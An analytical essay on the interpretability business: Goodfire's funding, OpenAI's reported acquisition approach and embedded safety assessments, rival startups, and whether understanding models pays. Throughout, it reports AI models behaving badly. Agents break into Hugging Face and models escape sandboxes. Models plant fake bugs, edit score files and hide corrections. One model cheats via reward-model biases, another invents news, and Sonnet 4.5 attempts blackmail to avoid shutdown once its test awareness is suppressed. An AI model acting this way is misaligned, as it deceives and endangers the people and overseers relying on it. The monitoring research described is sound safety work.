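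By February 2026 Goodfire described a platform that its researchers used both in their own work and alongside customers. It said it engages "deeply and selectively" with teams that build high-stakes or frontier systems, and it invited a few "design partners" who wanted custom models. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) calls Goodfire a "neolab", meaning a company that pursues research neglected by "scaling labs" such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The article reprints the company's release, but its headline gives the wrong amount.

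Goodfire promised to help people debug models at every stage, so the technology changed less than the table suggests. The intended buyer changed more. Ember's customers paid by the token and could sign up without talking to anyone, while Goodfire's 2026 partners work directly with its staff. Goodfire has since returned in part to its earlier way of selling with Silico, which it sells by the seat.

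Yanda Erlich of B Capital, which led the largest round, came from Weights & Biases, which makes software that records what happens during training runs. He said in the release that thousands of its customers could track their experiments but couldn't understand why their models behaved as they did. On this view, every team that pays to track its training is a possible customer for interpretability. These teams are a much larger market than the frontier developers alone, but they would have to be willing to pay to learn the cause of a fault when they could often just change the data and train again.

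Anthropic's investment in Goodfire's April 2025 round was its first direct investment in another startup. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for turning neural networks into systems people can understand and steer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2% of the round. At a valuation of $200 million, that bought about 0.5% of Goodfire.

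### Revenue and customers

Goodfire has not published its revenue. Dynatrace bought Arize for somewhat more than twenty times Arize's yearly subscription revenue, which allows a rough comparison. At twenty times revenue, Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion would correspond to about $62 million a year. That is about 5,200 Silico seats at $12,000 a year each, or 62 projects at $1 million each. Balsam has said that individual subscriptions don't make significant money, so the investors were almost certainly paying for growth they expected later.

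Goodfire's customer list is hard to interpret because the company calls most of them partners. Rakuten is the clearest commercial case because it put one of Goodfire's probes into production. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes Prima Mente as one of the first customers. The funding announcement also lists Microsoft as a partner but doesn't describe the work or say whether Microsoft pays for it.

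Usage figures don't settle the question either. Contrary Research reported in 2025 that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling each month, but the starting number could have been tiny, and most of the users the report mentions were researchers. Contrary Research also cites an estimate of about $10 billion for the "explainable AI" market in 2025. That market includes older explanation software sold to banks and insurers, so the estimate reveals little about demand for tools that read activations.

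According to the same profile, the main commercial risk is that the developers who most need interpretability can afford to build it themselves. They can also hire Goodfire's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company.

### The reported approach from OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff scrambled over the summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the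 work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

In an account relayed by IT之家, people familiar with the talks said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

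The Information does not name these people, and a price that an executive floats in conversation is much weaker evidence of value than a signed offer. Goodfire's shareholders would also benefit from reports of a price more than four times its last valuation. The account of why the talks failed is plausible, though. If OpenAI owned Goodfire, Anthropic and Google would have little reason to give Goodfire's researchers access to their unreleased models, so Goodfire would have lost several potential customers.

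The reported price is also hard to reconcile with Neel Nanda's guess that no frontier developer would pay more than $25 million for methods of training on model internals, since it is 200 times that amount. But a buyer would have acquired the whole company, including researchers who are hard to hire and work on many other problems, and could have stopped competitors from using them. OpenAI has had its own interpretability researchers for years, so the report, if accurate, suggests that a developer facing a serious, unexplained failure may want more help than its own team can give.

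### What Goodfire does inside OpenAI

The two companies did reach a smaller agreement. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced the first phase of a programme of embedded assessments, in which outside experts work with its internal models and systems for an extended period. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

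OpenAI chose four organisations. METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

| Assessor | Task | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
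| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and help with alignment | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

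Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to analyse models during training. IT之家, summarising Goodfire's announcement, calls the work "model forensics". The researchers will have deep access to internal models and systems, including signals from the training process. They will look for known risks and unexpected behaviour, and try to find problems that ordinary monitoring would miss.

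ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI chooses from this list according to each assessor's task, so the list doesn't show which items Goodfire receives. Monitoring a training run through the model's internals would require at least activations from the checkpoints.

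### Contract work or independent assessment

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role "seems a lot like" contract work for OpenAI. He is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability but doesn't regard that help as a check on the company. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him, made a similar complaint about the programme as a whole. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he contrasts auditors who have an employee's access with people "being hired to do a specific job".

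A comparison with Apollo Research supports the criticism. Apollo will examine four claims that could turn out to be false, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a change just because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's published task contains no such claim. If its researchers find a fault, they succeed by helping OpenAI fix it, and the public may never learn about it.

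OpenAI has described independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods and make a claim or assessment about a model's abilities. Goodfire is bringing its own methods, but a monitoring and debugging service for OpenAI's researchers does not have to produce an assessment that outsiders can use.

Goodfire also has a commercial conflict of interest. Its managers reportedly refused to sell the company because they wanted to sell to several AI developers, and OpenAI is one of the largest. Goodfire could lose that business if it published a severe report, whether or not OpenAI is paying for the present work. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also owns half of one percent of Goodfire, whose researchers will see OpenAI's unreleased work. The stake gives Anthropic almost no control, and confidentiality terms can address much of the remaining concern, but OpenAI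 has a good reason to limit what Goodfire publishes.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mowshowitz points out that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak with employees it has not already approved.

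OpenAI gives two main reasons for the programme. One is that public reports from independent assessors can show people how a lab evaluates and manages its risks. This reason fits Apollo much better than Goodfire, whose main audience is inside OpenAI. The other is that outsiders with enough access may find failures that OpenAI did not anticipate. This fits Goodfire's role, because a researcher who notices a model learning to cheat halfway through a training run can tell the people who can stop it, whereas a report published four months later would come too late.

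OpenAI also links the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it contributes little to this commitment unless the findings reach someone outside OpenAI. The companies could make the arrangement more independent without ending the debugging work, such as by having Goodfire agree in advance to publish how many serious faults it finds and how many OpenAI corrects before the model goes into use.

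Goodfire says the purpose of its agreement with OpenAI is to help improve alignment and safety. Work inside OpenAI could also lead to Goodfire's first published results from training on internal signals at frontier scale, if OpenAI lets Goodfire publish them.

### The smaller companies

Other startups have raised much less money, and several have moved away from selling interpretability tools as such.

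| Company | Main product | Early funding |
|---|---|---|
| Guide Labs | Language models designed to be interpretable | About $9 million |
| Martian | A router that chooses a model for each request | $9 million |
| Tilde | Tools for improving models through their internals, and the infrastructure behind them | $8 million |
| CTGT | Software that makes companies' models follow their policies | About $7 million |
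| Wisent | Activation-based guardrails | £250,000–£500,000 |

Guide Labs differs from Goodfire mainly in its technical approach, which is to build models that people can interpret from the start. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 study of saliency maps, co-founded the company. Its Steerling-8B, an open-weight language model released in 2026, passes information through a layer whose entries represent concepts. Users can see which concepts contributed to an output and adjust them. Cynthia Rudin also argued for interpretable models in lending.

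Because Guide Labs builds concepts into a layer of its model, nobody has to search for features after training, though the layer may still pass on information that its labels don't describe. Customers have to adopt Guide Labs' model, which makes the approach harder to sell. A company that already uses a much larger model from OpenAI or Anthropic would have to value the explanations enough to accept weaker performance.

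Martian's founders began with research on how language models work, but the company's best-known product is a router. It predicts how well each available model would answer a request and sends the request to the model with the best balance of quality and cost. Customers can verify the savings from their bills, and they don't need to know whether the predictions came from an understanding of the models or from ordinary statistics on the models' past answers. Martian can therefore succeed without showing that interpretability is useful.

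Tilde released Sieve, a system that used sparse autoencoders for fine control of a model's behaviour, a week before Goodfire launched Ember. By August 2025, according to Contrary Research, Tilde had shifted towards infrastructure that spreads the cost of training interpretability tools over many uses. CTGT sells to companies that need their models to follow rules, such as those in regulated industries. It drew attention in 2025 by claiming it could remove political censorship from a DeepSeek model by changing the model's internal features, without retraining. Fine-tuning can also remove such censorship, so CTGT's advantage would have to be speed, cost or fewer side effects.

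Wisent also changes models through their activations, but it works from small sets of contrasting examples instead of a large feature dictionary. The probe and steering results described earlier suggest this is a sensible choice for many customers. However, it gives Wisent little protection from competition, because a capable engineer can reproduce the basic method in about a day.

Two other companies sell to scientists. Reticular applies sparse autoencoders to protein models. Leap Laboratories, based in London, started with tools for examining what image classifiers had learned, then built a "Discovery Engine" that trains models on a customer's dataset and extracts the patterns they find. Leap doesn't need a large foundation model or access to the activations of anyone else's model, but it competes with statisticians who could analyse the same dataset directly.

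### What public-benefit status requires

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. According to its seed announcement, that purpose is to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. Goodfire says its status makes it responsible for advancing AI safety and preventing misuse of its technology, though the legal requirements are weaker than this might suggest.

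The rules for public benefit corporations vary by state. Most venture-backed American companies incorporate in Delaware, where a public benefit corporation must name at least one specific benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, but they don't have to put the benefit first. A court will generally accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

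The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it, unless its charter requires this. Members of the public can't sue the directors for neglecting the benefit. Shareholders of a private company can, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares between them. Anthropic's original stake in Goodfire would have been too small to qualify by itself. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove the company's public benefit status.

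In return, directors of a public benefit corporation may accept a lower bid that better serves its purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must normally seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control of it for cash. But no company has to sell merely because someone offers a high price, so Goodfire could have refused OpenAI without this status, and its managers reportedly gave a financial reason for refusing.

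These rules do not require Goodfire to publish its methods, turn away a customer or report a client's safety failures. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business.

Unlike a venture-funded company, Transluce, a non-profit founded in 2024, has no shareholders and can't distribute a surplus to its founders or donors. It relies largely on donations and has released tools that anyone can use, including written descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody at Transluce can get rich from a sale to OpenAI, which removes one reason to protect a client.

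Transluce's legal form does not give it better access, however. It depends on OpenAI's permission as much as Goodfire does, and its first assessment lasts only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how OpenAI uses its alignment tests to decide what to release.

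## Whether understanding models gives their developers a competitive edge

A developer with its own interpretability team could profit from the research without selling it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that companies keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. He gave mortgage lending as an example of work where the law is the obstacle, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would therefore try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations.

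Amodei's evidence was technical, and he named no customer, contract or sum of money. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so those features could be about 3% of the total. Its researchers had traced how a model, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, went from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Some of the teams that found a planted fault in a model had made good use of interpretability tools.

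Amodei also wanted the essay to influence competitors. He told those who disliked the idea of Anthropic having this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves. He mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, and thanked Goodfire's Tom McGrath for comments on a draft. A month earlier, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he had said that Anthropic's early interpretability work had little or no commercial value, and cited it as proof of the company's commitment to safety. The commercial advantage he described in the essay was therefore something Anthropic planned to gain in the future.

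### What developers have said since

Anthropic's more recent explanation of its research focuses on safety. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a shift from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

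Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it said it would choose safety problems by its "comparative advantage", favoring those its researchers are best placed to solve, and test its progress by experiment. OpenAI has shown interest too. It reportedly considered buying Goodfire and has brought in Goodfire's researchers to monitor training.

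Interpretability could still benefit a developer commercially by helping it win customers who need explanations, run cheaper safeguards, fix training problems faster, or design better training methods and architectures.

### Customers who need explanations

Amodei's argument is hard to make for mortgage lending, because American lenders can already get the reasons they must give refused applicants from a simple scorecard or from Shapley values. A language model would have to predict defaults considerably better than existing systems to justify the extra trouble. It might be more useful for work that depends on long documents and has no scorecard, such as assessing insurance claims.

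The explanation would also have to be right. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, so the reasons an applicant received could depend on which team's map the developer used. Claude can describe its own reasons, but so can any language model, and the description may leave out what actually caused the decision.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from large companies, which is the closest thing to evidence of sales. That focus covers much more than interpretability, including testing, security and the rules Claude follows. VentureBeat, writing for business readers, presented interpretability research as one thing that set Anthropic apart from other developers. The research may help Anthropic's reputation, but neither article measures how many customers it brought in.

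### Cheaper safeguards

The best-measured benefit is the money saved by probes, which let Google detect requests for help with cyberattacks at about a fiftieth of the cost of using a language model alone. But Anthropic has a similar system and both companies have described their methods publicly, so probes probably help each company keep up with the other rather than get ahead. Using probes also requires little understanding of the model.

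More accurate safeguards could be worth more than cheaper ones. Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5.2, which has strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available to approved organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Every false alarm therefore gives a paying customer a different model from the one they chose.

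In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Customers will notice an improvement of this size. Better probes may have contributed, but so may better training examples or a decision to allow more kinds of request. Anthropic's figures don't separate these causes.

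### Reading what a model leaves unsaid

A developer repairing a fault first needs to know where to look. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a tool for this. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that language models have something with a similar function, but they don't claim that the models have experiences.

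Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that a model's activations at one layer make it more likely to say, now or later:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

The table J records how a small change in the activations h affects the final-layer activations for the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. The function norm rescales the result, and U converts it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

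In a toy model with two words, the final-layer direction is (1, 0) for "bread" and (0, 1) for "fake". The later layers swap the two activations, so J turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.8). Without the rescaling, "fake" scores 0.8 and "bread" 0.2, and softmax gives "fake" about 65%. The logit lens, an older method, omits J and would rank "bread" first.

The J-lens needs no labelled examples, and a developer calculates J only once for each model. In a model with 4,096 activations per token and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full reading of one layer takes about 850 million operations per token, roughly a nineteenth of what an 8-billion-parameter judge needs. A monitor for a few chosen words can use each word's direction as a probe, which takes about 8,000 operations per chosen word.

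Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from the audit Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Opus 4.6:

| What the model did | Words the lens ranked highly |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system being scored | "manipulation", "realistic" |
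| Replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one and did not disclose it | "hiding", "secret" |
| Had a second AI agent approve its action, then treated the approval as a person's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

An investigator could find most of these actions by reading the transcripts. The lens adds information about timing and intent, since in the first case "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. But these four cases don't show how often the same words appear when a model is behaving honestly, which an operator would need to know before using those words as alarms.

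The J-lens also has limits that make it unsuitable as the only monitor. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers. The part of the activations it reads plays little role in routine processing. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked that part, Claude still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning. Unwanted behaviour that has become automatic through training might therefore not appear in the readings at all.

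Other developers can use the method too. Neuronpedia has readings for open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one of these models.

### Repairing training faults

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on the model from Anthropic's blind audit, which secretly exploited the biases of reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the audited model.

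This could save an investigator time, because the team that could only prompt this model failed to discover its objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't might have missed the significance of "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

The lens also detected a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, it ranked words such as "trick" and "secretly" highly at the start of the model's answers, but almost never did so for a normal model. The words already appeared after training on artificial documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. A developer who saw this signal in a real training run could stop before paying for the next stage.

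Anthropic has recently made its commercial models less likely to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It gave the models over 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A customer who lets Claude work unsupervised would value this change highly. Interpretability may have helped Anthropic achieve it, but the models differ in many ways, so the figures don't show what caused the fall or how long the fix would have taken without looking inside the model.

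### Interpretability in release decisions

Developers use system cards to report how they tested a model before releasing it. Anthropic has used interpretability in its cards mainly to check whether a model's good behaviour in tests is genuine. In 2025, for example, its researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this kind of check with the J-lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still refused in most of the others, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. A release panel would learn that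 the original result overstated how well the model behaves, although its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

Internal evidence can also change how a panel interprets a known failure. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a conversation in which the model received false search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and invented good news about interpretability. The J-lens ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" highly while the model read the results, so it had probably taken them for an attack, although its response looks like an attempt to hide something embarrassing. Inventing the good news was still a fault, but training the model to disclose embarrassing facts might not fix it.

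By November 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability as one of four kinds of evidence in its assessment of Mythos 5.2, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also reported that Fable and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect they were being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

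It is unclear how much evidence from interpretability affects the decision to release a model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. If no rule specifies which results would stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether the decision would have been different without interpretability.

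OpenAI's reported finding about GPT-6 Astra concerns the model's written reasoning. A developer can check this without access to the model's activations, but the check becomes less useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

### A training method based on the workspace

The strongest measured result for a new training method also comes from Gurnee and colleagues. If a model reasons using representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves when nobody asks. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

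1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let Haiku work on each and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
3. Haiku wrote an answer with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles from the text and trained Haiku to produce the answer without them.

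They then tested Haiku without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on work in which an agent had planted a false software bug. In the other, hidden instructions told it to deceive a user. A language model graded its dishonesty from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with the new ethical concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
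| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column is good evidence that the theory behind the method is at least partly right, because removing the concepts that training had added reversed much of the improvement. But for a developer, the important comparison is with other training that costs the same. These results compare Haiku before and after the training, so they don't show that the method is better than training Haiku directly on honest answers. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason from written principles, would be another useful comparison.

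### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability might also help developers design a better network. The usual example begins with induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Alvarez" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head locates the first "Mrs" and copies what followed it. A March 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes much of this research, discusses the hypothesis that these heads are the main way language models learn from examples in a prompt.

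Transformers do this with attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by updating a memory of fixed size as they read, but early versions were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two artificial tasks, one of which they modelled on induction heads. They found that existing state-space models had trouble recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens with one another, and designed a layer called H3 to do both:

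output = Q ⊙ S₂(S₁(K) ⊙ V)

The model calculates three lists of numbers, Q, K and V, from each token, and ⊙ multiplies their matching entries. S₁ carries K forward from the previous token, and S₂ stores results over a long stretch of text. When the model reads "Alvarez", S₁(K) still represents "Mrs", so multiplying it by V links the two words, and S₂ stores the link. When "Mrs" appears again, Q retrieves "Alvarez".

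A language model built from H3 layers came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A 125-million-parameter version that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues extended the set of tasks used to design H3 and used it to design Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions (weighted sums over earlier tokens) and multiplications like those in H3. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that Hyena matched transformers on texts of about 2,000 tokens with 20% less training computation, though only in small models.

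Interpretability influenced both designs, since both teams used its findings to choose their tests, but it was not the only influence. Researchers had tested neural networks on recalling paired items since at least 2014, when the Neural Turing Machine paper included such a task. Work on induction heads gave researchers a better reason to believe this ability mattered for language.

Designs derived from H3 and Hyena are now used in working products. The DNA model Evo 2 combines Hyena-style layers with attention. Mamba, a state-space design from 2023, uses an adapted version of the H3 layer, and companies including AI21, IBM and Nvidia have released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention. None of these is among the most capable general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full designs for their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those contain similar layers.

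Even if understanding models can give their developers a competitive edge, Anthropic gained no exclusive advantage from its research on induction heads. It published the research, and academic researchers, many of them at Stanford, turned the idea into new architectures that any company could use.

### What would show an advantage

The simplest argument against a competitive edge is that companies have built comparable models while doing different amounts of interpretability research. In 2025 Amodei described Google DeepMind and OpenAI as having "some interpretability efforts" and urged them to do more, yet both still compete closely with Anthropic. Chinese developers of leading open-weight models have published far less interpretability research than Anthropic.

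Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly, but nobody has traced the growth to interpretability. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Even detailed accounts probably wouldn't show how much interpretability contributes to revenue, because customers pay for Claude as a whole, with no separate charge for interpretability.

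Comparing developers' scores on capability tests can't rule out a competitive advantage from interpretability research. Differences in computing power, data or staff could hide a modest benefit. Published methods also help competitors, which would make the companies look equal even if the research were valuable to all of them. If interpretability made safeguards cheaper, it would raise a company's profits without improving its scores.

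A developer could measure internally how much it benefits from understanding its models. It could assign each training fault at random to a team that may use the model's activations or to one that may use only the data and outputs. Both teams would have equal staff and computing time, including the time used to run the tools. The developer would record how long each team took to find the cause, whether the repair worked and what else it damaged.

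A large developer could test whether internal tools shorten repairs, though it would take patience. Suppose the tools reduced the typical repair from ten days to seven, and about two-thirds of repairs took between half and twice the typical time. The developer would then need about 120 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Release decisions would be easier to study. The release panel could record its decision before seeing the interpretability evidence and decide again afterwards. After several releases, the developer would know how often the evidence had delayed a model or prevented an unnecessary delay. The developer could test Amodei's original argument by having its sales staff offer explanations based on the model's internals to a random half of the banks and insurers they approach, then comparing how many in each half sign a contract.

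## What drug development shows about paying for mechanism

AI developers have not yet shown that understanding their models earns them more money. Drug companies have faced a similar question for much longer. They sell medicines based on trial results, often before anyone knows how the medicines work, and patients and insurers still buy them. AI companies might likewise be able to sell models on tested performance alone, in which case few customers would pay for interpretability. The history of drug development partly supports this view, but in some cases knowing a mechanism was very valuable.

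### What the American regulator requires

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Evidence of effectiveness must come from well-controlled studies, usually randomised trials. The company must also discuss the scientific rationale for the drug, but it doesn't have to prove how the drug works.

A drug's label has a separate heading for mechanism of action, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. As Virginia Commonwealth University summarises the rule, the company must either describe the established mechanism in humans under that heading or state that the information is lacking. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) already contained much the same rule. A drug company can therefore comply by saying that it doesn't know, an option American lenders don't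 have when they refuse a loan.

Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, but researchers still disagree about why it works. The gap between a useful dose and a poisonous one is small, so doctors regularly measure lithium levels in patients' blood. This monitoring makes the drug reasonably safe even though nobody fully understands how it works.

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is one of the world's most common painkillers. Researchers still debate how it relieves pain, but they know how an overdose damages the liver. The body turns some of the drug into a toxic by-product, which a substance called glutathione normally neutralises. A large overdose uses up the glutathione, so doctors give acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more. In this case, understanding the harm was more useful than understanding the benefit. A company that can easily test whether a model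 works might likewise pay only to find out why it fails.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argues that people accrue "intellectual debt" when they accept a machine-learning system's answers without looking for the theories behind them. A later version of the essay begins with the label of the wakefulness drug Provigil, where the maker admits it doesn't know how the drug works. Scientists took about a century to explain aspirin, and they may never explain some other drugs.

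Like borrowing money, using a drug before anyone can explain how it works is often sensible. If doctors had waited for an explanation of aspirin, patients would have missed a century of pain relief. The problems come later, and they can grow as people combine drugs. Someone who knows how two drugs work can often predict whether they will interact badly. Without that knowledge, somebody has to test the combination, and the number of pairs rises quickly, from 190 for 20 drugs to 4,950 for 100. A business that connects many AI agents to one another has a similar problem.

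### The argument for testing first

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine is right to put tested accuracy before explanation. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is much less complete, so a well-run trial is often more reliable than the theory behind it.

London's best evidence is the harm that plausible theories have done. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took it had more cancer and more deaths. London also mentions the repeated failure of Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid plaques. That example is weaker now,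 since the FDA has approved two amyloid drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, after they modestly slowed the disease in trials.

He would treat a medical AI system much like a drug. Its developer would name the tasks it is for, test it on each against current practice, and discourage other uses. Rejecting a more accurate system because nobody can explain it would deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis.

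A pneumonia model is a hard case for this view. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. That is true, but the researchers noticed the danger because another model trained on the same data was simple enough to read. Testing accuracy on more hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because those records would contain the same pattern.

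*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who checks a system's advice can catch some of the mistakes that an explanation would have exposed.

### How companies found new kinds of drug

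London's argument concerns whether to use an existing product. Knowledge of mechanism may help companies more when they are looking for new ones. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined the 259 drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. They focused on the 75 that were first in class, meaning each worked through a new mechanism.

In target-based discovery, researchers choose a protein they believe matters in a disease and look for a molecule that acts on it. In phenotypic screening, they try compounds on cells or animals and look for a useful effect without first choosing a target. Swinney and Anthony found that phenotypic screening had produced more first-in-class small-molecule drugs than target-based discovery, even though the industry had concentrated on the target-based approach.

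In 2014, Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis extended the period by five years and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

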